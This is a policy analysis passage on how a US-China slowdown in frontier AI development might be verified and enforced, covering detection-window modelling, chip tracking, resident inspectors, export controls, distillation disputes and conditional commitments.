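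Under the same formulas, meeting the nuclear standard of a 90% chance of detection within 12 months needs an m of 0.19, which would cost each country 5.2 for an agreement worth 1.5. The most that either country would spend on monitoring gives a 49% chance of detection in that time. A negotiator who insisted on near-certain detection would therefore get no agreement in this example unless monitoring became much cheaper.

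### Why the window shrinks during an honest pause

The window gets shorter even if both countries comply, because they keep installing chips while their models stay the same. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so under the square-root rule research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme launched after a year of compliance would do its own research twice as fast as one launched on the first day, although the visible gap between the two countries would be the same. The window shrinks by less than half because the follower also gains from diffusion, which does not grow with its chips.

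| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so after month 18.9 the agreement is worth less than a race. A fixed inspection standard can fail earlier. Inspectors who need ten months to find a breach are fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later, when the window for catching one has shrunk to 8.61 months. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time or an earlier scheduled restart.

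The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower gets 61% of its progress from diffusion, not 81% | 8.0 |
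| Follower gets 41% of its progress from diffusion | 2.5 |
| Follower has equal compute but is still six months behind | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes a joint pause safer. In Gan's model, it cuts the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of pausing to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat, and monitoring is worth more to both, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

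Nearly equal rivals have much less time to catch a breach. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement between such rivals could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. If the two countries were also equal in capability, any secret advance would put the cheating country ahead at once. Cooperation could then hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead took 12 months' worth of progress, but it could never hold if six months' worth were enough.

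The United States and China may be closer to these hard cases than to the main example. If China would need only about seven months to catch up, the window barely exceeds the minimum on the first day. Halving the cost of monitoring would help a lot. For the follower that gets 41% of its progress from diffusion, it would move the last month from 2.5 to about 18.

The dates are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the price of monitoring is also assumed. The result depends on how dangerous a race would be. When racing carries an 80% risk, as it does in the full model, a leader that discovers a breach would do better to stay paused than to join the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat believable,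 and cooperation can hold from then until month 10.4.

### Tracking chips and looking for hidden ones

A government could cheat by using hidden chips or by misusing those it has declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements and concludes that the search for hidden chips is the part most likely to fail.

New chips are easier to track. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), compute is one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI requires it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends following chips from the factory instead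 of trying to find secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips in each registered data centre and install cameras to check that none left. This could start at once if governments allowed it. Chips could eventually report their own location, but they would first need much better protection against tampering.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold 1.12 million of the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after more work. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and visible data centres. The missing 1.5% would still be about 300,000 chips,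 more than twice as many as Huawei's huge site at Horinger probably holds. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team admits "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says its members' intuitions differed.

China is a particularly difficult case because smugglers brought in perhaps a third of its compute, and a manufacturer's sales records would often identify only a middleman. To comply fully, Beijing would have to declare chips that American law had tried to keep out of China.

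Satellite images help most with large sites. In one public test, a program that classified such images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be hard to conceal. A developer could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about nine days with 10,000 H100-equivalents running at half their peak 16-bit speed.

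A small hidden programme would also be slow, which gives the other side more time. Suppose that the leading Chinese company uses 100,000 H100-equivalents for research, that Chinese models are five months behind, and that half of their progress comes from diffusion. By the catch-up formula and the square-root rule, a secret programme would then take:

- about seven months to catch up with 100,000 H100-equivalents
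- about 14 months with 10,000
- about two years with 1,000

Gan's windows are shorter than they need to be in such cases, because Gan assumes that the cheat runs its entire research programme in secret. If inspectors tracked every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow and the window would shrink much more slowly, though better algorithms would still speed up the secret work.

Limits on research are harder to check than limits on large training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that developers worked out about half of the new methods in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips. Nobody could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so anyone cheating would eventually need bigger, more visible tests.

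A secret project also needs people who keep quiet. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people at most have the relevant skills, and suggests offering rewards to those who report a breach, and asylum to them and their families. America's financial regulator already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowing will become less effective as AI systems take over research, because fewer people will be involved who could report a breach. However, governments may accept much closer surveillance of AI systems than of scientists.

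### Checking what the known chips are doing

A chip count does not show what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which the operator records each job and inspectors rerun a sample to verify the records. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run. To rerun jobs safely, the two governments need a data centre that both trust to keep secrets.

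A cruder method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections inside it and very slow ones to other groups. The group could still run models that answer users' questions, but it would be of little use in a large training run spread across many groups. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code, and engineers could probably build such groups with minor changes to existing equipment.

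Most other technical methods need years of development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could use these human methods soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. A state could probably get around the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress.

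Several weak methods can add up to a useful deterrent. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 15% chance of exposing a breach within the window, at least one would succeed 39% of the time, which is above Gan's 32%. The true figure would be lower because the chances aren't independent: a government that keeps its staff silent in interviews will also be better at preventing leaks.

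False alarms are a serious weakness of automatic checks. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a monitoring design, points out that faulty hardware, as well as cheating, can cause a mismatch in the records. If inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they excuse them all, a cheating party can blame its violations on malfunctions. The draft proposes that the parties agree in advance to disclose more in steps until they can tell the cause. Those steps use up part of the response window. Gan's game assumes that every finding is true, so it leaves out this problem.

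### Inspectors inside the companies

Choussat and Khoja argue that a slowdown could begin without new technology, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips were doing, but not change anything. Most AI companies keep detailed logs of experiments, and many record employees' screens, so much of the monitoring system already exists.

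Inspectors with this access could enforce rules that they could not enforce by counting chips. To check compliance with a ban on automated AI research, they could start with the jobs using the most compute and find out what each was for. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or compare a model's abilities before and after extra training. Trusted AI systems would help them read the enormous volume of material.

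A good domestic precedent is the American nuclear regulator, which has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. International precedents are weaker. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. Governments may be reluctant to make an accusation that an inspection could disprove.

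Resident inspectors would make it very hard for a known company to break the rules on its own premises, but they would be much less useful against a secret state project elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja expect to find such projects by comparing chip makers' records with declared compute, then checking satellite images and electricity use, and say this would measure the number of chips "confidently". That is too optimistic for chips already sold, because many have no known owner. Inspectors might still notice indirect signs of a secret project, such as senior researchers who stop coming to work.

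### The conflict between inspection and secrecy

Gan's cost of monitoring covers only the resources it uses. What the inspectors learn may harm a country more. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a state.

An inspector inside an American laboratory could learn research methods that China lacks, help somebody steal a model, or find out where a data centre is vulnerable. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a claim that a $20,000 attack could shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The United States would also risk more than China, because it is ahead and its secrets are worth more to China than China's are to it.

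Leaks through inspections would also shorten the response window, because they are a form of diffusion. If inspections doubled the rate of diffusion, China's catch-up time would fall from about seven months to about five and a half.

Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal most of this. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems, and foreign agents can bribe or coerce insiders or break into the networks. The company Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) and concluded, according to The Washington Times (2025), that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory.

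The reply is partly right. American secrets are not safe now, so opponents of inspections should not count them all as a new loss. But Gladstone's conclusion comes from interviews, and a spy who gets some documents learns less than an inspector who may read everything and ask questions. American companies could also improve their security, which a permanent foreign presence would make harder.

Governments could reduce the loss by limiting what information leaves the data centre. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which devices on a data centre's cables record its traffic and inspectors receive only digital fingerprints of the records. The fingerprints don't reveal the content, but they would expose any later change to it. Inspectors then pick records at random, and the operator puts the originals into a sealed offline system that gives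 only the kinds of answers both sides agreed on beforehand. The system is meant to work with existing chips and to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, but it is still at the design stage. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now. That would be worthwhile even if neither government had decided to slow down, because the work takes years and the political opportunity might be brief.

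### How likely detection would be

If the two countries let inspectors into each other's companies, tracked all new chips and protected whistleblowers, the chance of finding a breach inside a declared frontier company within seven months might be 75%. For a hidden site, it might be 50% if the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents and about 25% if it had 10,000. The smaller site would need about 14 months to catch up, however, so the chance of finding it in time would be about 44% (two seven-month periods at 25% each).

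These figures are judgements, and those for hidden sites are especially uncertain. All are above 32%, so if Beijing's stakes resembled those in Gan's example, this much inspection would probably deter it from cheating. With satellites, intelligence and sales records alone, the chance of catching the smaller site might be 10% within seven months and 19% within 14, which would be too low to deter cheating.

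## Limiting states that do not join

If China refused to sign, its companies could use every chip they could get, and foreign inspectors would have no right to check. The United States could then accept a catch-up time of about seven months, try to lengthen it, or try to change Beijing's mind. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, explains why the choice matters to supporters of a slowdown. If AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept limits on itself only if China slows down too. On this view, strict chip controls would slow China without its consent.

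### Chip controls since 2025

Export controls restrict AI indirectly, by limiting access to chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that their real target is advanced AI, which needs enormous amounts of compute. American law also claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. Since November 2023, the licence requirement has depended on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, confirms that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips even if it installs them elsewhere.

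Washington has changed course several times since then:

- In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it said it would allow them again.
- In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration.
- On 8 December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. FDD (2025), a think tank that opposed the deal, described the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the H20.
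- In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, published the conditions in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The text in the Federal Register caps shipments of a chip to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requires buyers to screen remote users.
- In November 2026 it restricted remote access to chips in other countries.

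The November rule addresses a large gap in the export controls. A Chinese company could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips and install them in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported on 6 November that Moonshot was looking for such a deal in Europe. According to the official announcement (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

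According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

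At half their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take about four months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough compute for small experiments and serve customers from unconnected data centres, but they cannot legally rent a cluster for a big training run without a licence. Operators who were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious because a data centre business needs new chips every year or two.

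Enforcement has been the weak point. Smugglers may have supplied a third of China's compute, and some of the trade went through established companies. Rhodium describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department put off restricting it for months, then added it and six other Southeast Asian entities to its blacklist on 23 November, after leaks made the case a scandal. The new rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips sent there could end up in Chinese hands.

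### What the controls do to China's pace

The rule had an effect within days. Moonshot dropped a plan to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. DeepSeek has been short of compute too. Lim's *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (2026) reports that in November it cut off long conversations and capped daily use for free users.

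Doubling the interval between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 would raise its average lag behind the frontier from five months to eight. This assumes that each model is two months behind on release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, so that the lag reaches eight months before the next release in the first case and 14 in the second. The average would rise further if the delayed models were also weaker on release, but China's overall lag would grow by less because other Chinese companies release models in between. Moonshot's forecast also assumes a complete cut-off, whereas the rule still allows small rentals and licences.

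Over several years, the result depends on how many chips China can make. Rhodium estimates the ratio of US compute to Chinese companies' compute under two policies. In the looser one, Trump bargains with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the stricter one, Washington enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

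| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Stricter | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The table helps assess the most common objection to controls, that they push China into making its own chips. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* grants that the controls bought time but argues that they also created an independent Chinese industry. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* lists the same worry beside the case for tighter limits. If the objection is entirely right, and strict controls turn slow Chinese growth into fast growth, the American advantage in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy, but in 2027 it would be much larger under the strict one. The drawback would come after 2030, when China would have an industry that American controls could no longer hold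 back.

The objection probably isn't entirely right, because selling chips to China has not stopped it from building its own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 decision as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written that summer, predicted that this would fail, since Chinese companies had every reason to prepare for the next ban. Beijing had already issued energy-efficiency rules that technically excluded the H20, and it later limited purchases of the H200. Moonshot evaded Chinese import controls as well as American export controls, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). China's drive for self-reliance began in earnest years ago, and neither selling it chips nor restricting them would end that drive now.

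Controls on the machines that make chips may matter more than controls on chips, because they determine which of the 2030 columns proves accurate. Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. But Export Compliance Daily's *US Seems 'Hesitant' to Control Chip Equipment to Avoid Hurting China Talks* (2025) reports that one technology policy researcher thought the administration was avoiding new limits on equipment for fear of upsetting trade talks.

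Rhodium's looser policy has one advantage for a slowdown, which is that an American cloud company can switch off rented chips as soon as talks fail, while nobody can recall chips that Nvidia has sold. If Washington wants leverage for a later deal, renting out compute under supervision is much better than exporting chips.

### Rare earths and the limits of pressure

China can retaliate. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, divide AI competition into layers and find that the United States and its partners dominate semiconductors and cloud computing, while China dominates critical raw materials, including the rare earths used in magnets for cars, weapons and factory machines.

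Beijing used that position in 2025. In April, during the tariff war, it put seven rare earths on its export control list. After BIS announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate American controls, China held back licences for rare earths and magnets, which threatened production lines around the world. Washington restricted chip-design software to put pressure on China in return, then withdrew the restriction. It also allowed sales of the H20 chip to China again. Lutnick suggested that this was a concession to get magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate there was no such trade. In November 2025 Washington also suspended for a year a rule extending its blacklist to companies owned by listed firms (BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025)).

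The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) concludes that fear of disrupted trade was reshaping American strategy. The 2025 record supports that. The November 2026 rule is evidence on the other side, since Washington imposed a major control on the day of a summit and the two presidents still met. But a slowdown might need tight controls for years. A government that plans to rely on chip controls should stockpile magnets first, because new mines and refineries take years to open.

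### The dispute over distillation

Chips limit China's own research. The rest of its progress comes from diffusion, and most of the public argument is about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The White House had made a more detailed charge in July. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, as saying that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model through a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between access methods to avoid detection.

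Distillation of US models is widespread in China. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated methods. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* describes the use of distillation in military work. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as standard practice, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

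People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. In the same Reuters investigation, also published by Deccan Chronicle as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), an American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The timing of Kimi K3 favours the second view. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot unveiled K3 about five weeks later. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but it must have built most of the model before Fable's release. It could have distilled earlier American models for longer, so the timing is stronger evidence against distillation from Fable than against distillation in general.

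American companies can make distillation harder without a new law. They can check who their customers are, close accounts used to ask suspiciously systematic questions, and hide their models' reasoning, since that text is especially useful for training other models. These measures seem to have some effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays at Z.ai and DeepSeek partly to new safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also cites the chip rule, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

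Blocking distillation would leave other channels open, such as published papers, new staff and American open-weight models. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that American firms also sell the training data they build to Chinese laboratories, and argues that existing law would let Washington stop the sales. But a country that slows alone wants its rival to copy its safety research. Its companies would have to publish that work while keeping secret the methods for building stronger models, which would be difficult because the two often overlap.

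### How much time each measure would buy

Gan estimates how restrictions on the follower would change how long it needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped. In the risk column, the leader is assumed to pause for as long as it can without being overtaken and to do safety research during the pause.

| Change | Catch-up time | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 months | 24% |
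| Cut the speed of its own research by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Halve the rate of diffusion | 14.9 months | 18% |

Halving the growth of research capacity, which Gan uses to represent limits on chips, therefore adds 1.3 months. Halving diffusion, which represents better security, adds 2.9 months. These results don't establish how much security is worth relative to chip controls, because the two changes are not equally large or equally hard to make, and Gan does not model their costs. Slower growth also doesn't change the follower's starting speed, so its effect has little time to build up in a 12-month race.

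The ranking also depends on how much the follower copies. Gan shows that a small percentage cut in the follower's own research adds that percentage of the lead to the catch-up time, while the same cut in diffusion adds that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. The estimates used here are a five-month lead and a seven-month catch-up time. With those, a 10% cut in Chinese research adds about 0.5 months and a 10% cut in diffusion adds about 0.2.

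Timing matters even more. The next table applies the simple catch-up formula to a five-month lead, assuming half of Chinese progress comes from diffusion. Halving compute slows research by 29% under the square-root rule.

| Measure | Catch-up time if it starts when the US halts | If it starts a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 6.9 months |
| Halve China's compute | 8.8 months | 9.9 months |
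| Halve diffusion | 8.1 months | 10.9 months |
| Both | 10.7 months | 15.9 months |

Restrictions that start early widen the lead while American companies are still moving at full speed. Starting early matters most for better security, because security keeps a growing lead from closing again. A government that might want to slow down in 2028 should therefore begin both measures in 2027. The figures in the last row are optimistic, since halving either quantity would be hard. The November rule alone is more likely to add about one month than two, because rented chips are only part of China's compute and some companies will find ways around it.

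### Trading pressure for a deal

Controls can also serve as a bargaining tool. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) assume that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Beijing could avoid threatened controls by agreeing, an incentive that disappears if the controls are permanent.

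The earlier calculation for Beijing's decision shows why it matters whether restrictions would end when China signs. The assumptions are the same: a joint slowdown is worth 0.5 to China, and the chance of a disaster is 20%. A Chinese government that gives itself a 70% chance of winning values the race at 0.56 and refuses to join. If it believes that refusing will bring restrictions that lower its chance of winning to 50%, the race is worth 0.40 and it should agree. But if the restrictions would continue after it signed, they might also lower the value of the slowdown to 0.35, and it should refuse.

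The threat works only if Beijing believes that Washington will impose the restrictions if China refuses and lift them if China agrees. Beijing has recent reasons to doubt both. Washington banned H20 sales to China and allowed them again within about three months, and it did not act against Megaspeed for much of 2026. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that the administration's deal-making contradicts its stated commitment to strict controls. Many members of Congress also want to write chip limits into law, which would take the decision to lift them away from the president who made the promise.

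Pressure can also spoil the talks it is meant to help. Yu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that the accusations over Kimi K3 were raising tensions between the two governments. Chinese commentators already see American appeals for a slowdown as a way to keep China behind, and a new embargo would look like proof. Washington could reduce this problem by publishing in advance which controls it would relax and which inspections China would have to accept first. It would also have to commit to slowing its own companies. At present it is tightening controls without asking Beijing for any limit on the pace of AI development.

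### Threatening to disrupt a rival's project

A harsher proposal is to deter a state from racing by threatening to sabotage its project, as in the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Scher and colleagues include sabotage in their treaty plan as a last resort, after export controls, sanctions and visa bans.

Deterrence of this kind needs a line that both sides recognise, good intelligence about who has crossed it, and an attack that does lasting damage. None of these is reliably available for AI. Training a larger model looks much like serving customers, and the automation of research is gradual. A cyberattack might ruin a training run, but developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the latest one. Destroying a large data centre would set its owner back a year or more, but it would be an act of war.

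Past attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then moved to a larger, secret weapons programme. Unlike Iran and Iraq, China has nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it could also attack American data centres, which are more numerous and worth more than its own.

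The threat also fits the present problem badly because Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind a state that makes a sudden bid to dominate all others. If the United States slowed down alone, China would break no promise by continuing at its old pace. Attacking China for that would violate the UN Charter, and few allies would support the attack. The threat would be more believable after a treaty between the two powers, when they would be acting together against a much weaker state. Even then, cutting off that state's chips would be safer than attacking it.

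### Russia, the Gulf states and other possible builders

If the United States and China did agree, other countries could still stay out. Scher and colleagues expect that a deal between the two without global enforcement would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years". Their draft combines penalties with benefits such as security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The Montreal Protocol also used both. It barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost its suppliers and customers in member countries. An AI treaty could similarly limit chip sales and cloud services to members.

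Outsiders differ greatly in what they could do.

| Role | Examples | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Could build near-frontier AI within a few years | South Korea, France, Britain, Japan | Imported chips; close ties to the US |
| Has AI developers but very little compute | Russia | Sanctions; no advanced chip production |
| Could host large data centres | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia | American licences; few frontier researchers |
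| Supplies essential parts | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Dependence on American technology and protection |

South Korea may be the most capable country outside the United States and China. It makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, its companies train their own models, and in October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply the country's government and industry with more than 260,000 chips. It is also an American ally that relies on American troops, so it would be unlikely to defy a treaty that Washington and Beijing both wanted.

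Russia would be more willing to defy a slowdown, but less able to benefit from doing so. Sber and Yandex build their own models, but since 2022 sanctions have cut them off from legal supplies of advanced chips, and the November rule covers remote access by Russian companies too. Russian developers also rely on Chinese work. T-Bank, for example, built its T-Pro model on Alibaba's Qwen. More American sanctions would add little pressure, so Beijing would have more influence over Russia than Washington would. If China joined a slowdown and stopped publishing stronger models, Russia would lose its best source of them.

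The Gulf states have money and energy but few frontier researchers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Each allotment has roughly as much computing power as Huawei's site at Horinger. The chips need American licences, so Washington can attach conditions directly to their export. Rhodium wrote in 2025 that the agreement with the UAE was supposed to contain security terms shutting out Chinese suppliers, but that the administration had not released them. Similar terms could ban training above a treaty's limit.

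As AI takes over more research, states that host data centres could start developing their own models, because a state with 100,000 chips and a strong open-weight model would need fewer human experts than it does today. American companies could also move work abroad. The November rule exempts qualifying American-owned data centres in the five newly restricted countries from the licence requirement, subject to reporting. An American slowdown law would therefore have to cover what American companies do overseas, or some of the banned training could move to Malaysia.

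### The countries that supply the parts

A strategy based on chips depends most on suppliers, which can undermine it without building AI. When Washington planned the original controls of 2022, it expected to have to force allies to comply, and it negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands (The Wire China, *Walling Off China*, 2025). The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron sell and service chipmaking machines. In 2025 both were still servicing equipment that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, relied on to make advanced chips. Without regular maintenance, those machines would gradually stop working, so a ban on servicing could reduce Chinese output faster than a ban on new sales.

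Such a ban would be expensive for the companies, since China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Allies also worry about American methods. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) reports that policymakers privately feared Washington might force companies such as ASML to set up in the United States. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States cannot match China's scale alone and needs a coalition, which such threats make harder to hold together.

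A supplier can help a rival without meaning to. Huawei used two little-known Chinese design firms to obtain processors for its Ascend chips from Taiwan's TSMC, which made Chinese production look stronger than it was. The November rule makes it harder for factories to accept orders from unapproved designers. Taiwan has also committed in a trade agreement to align its export controls with American ones, but Yee (2026), in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*, asks what alignment requires.

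A supplier that lost its Chinese customers to protect an American slowdown would reasonably want something in return, such as compensation or a say in how long the slowdown lasted. Scher and colleagues allow for this. Their Executive Council starts with the United States and China but could admit states with particular leverage over AI development. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have more of that leverage than almost any other state. Taiwan would be the hardest to admit, because Beijing does not accept it as a state.

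## Terms that protect the state that complies

Chip controls and inspections reduce what a complying state loses if China refuses to join a slowdown, or joins and cheats. The wording of the commitment can reduce the loss further. Even the people who design these agreements think they could easily fail. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's designers see roughly a 48% chance that their deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, which is about 6% a year if the risk is the same each year.

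### Restraint that depends on the rival

The safest commitment takes effect only when the rival's does. On 6 December Amodei said the American AI industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of that "very low" but said "we should try". Betz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that the freeze would have to be verifiable. If Beijing refused such an offer, the United States would lose no relative capability, but nobody would gain time for safety work.

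A weaker condition depends on the rival's progress and doesn't need its consent. The United States could slow down alone and lift the limit once its lead fell to a floor of, say, three months. Suppose it starts five months ahead and half of Chinese progress comes from diffusion. Under the catch-up formula, American companies could then work at half speed for about five months before the lead fell to the floor, or at three-quarters speed for about 16 months. The lead is hard to measure because a Chinese company could keep its best model private, so the floor should be a month or two higher than the smallest lead Washington could tolerate.

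### Small steps, slower progress and safety research

Governments that distrust each other can divide a large commitment into short rounds. In each round, a complying state gives up at most roughly the cut in speed multiplied by the length of the round. If two countries agreed to go 20% slower for three months and one cheated, the other would lose about 0.6 months of progress and could refuse the next round.

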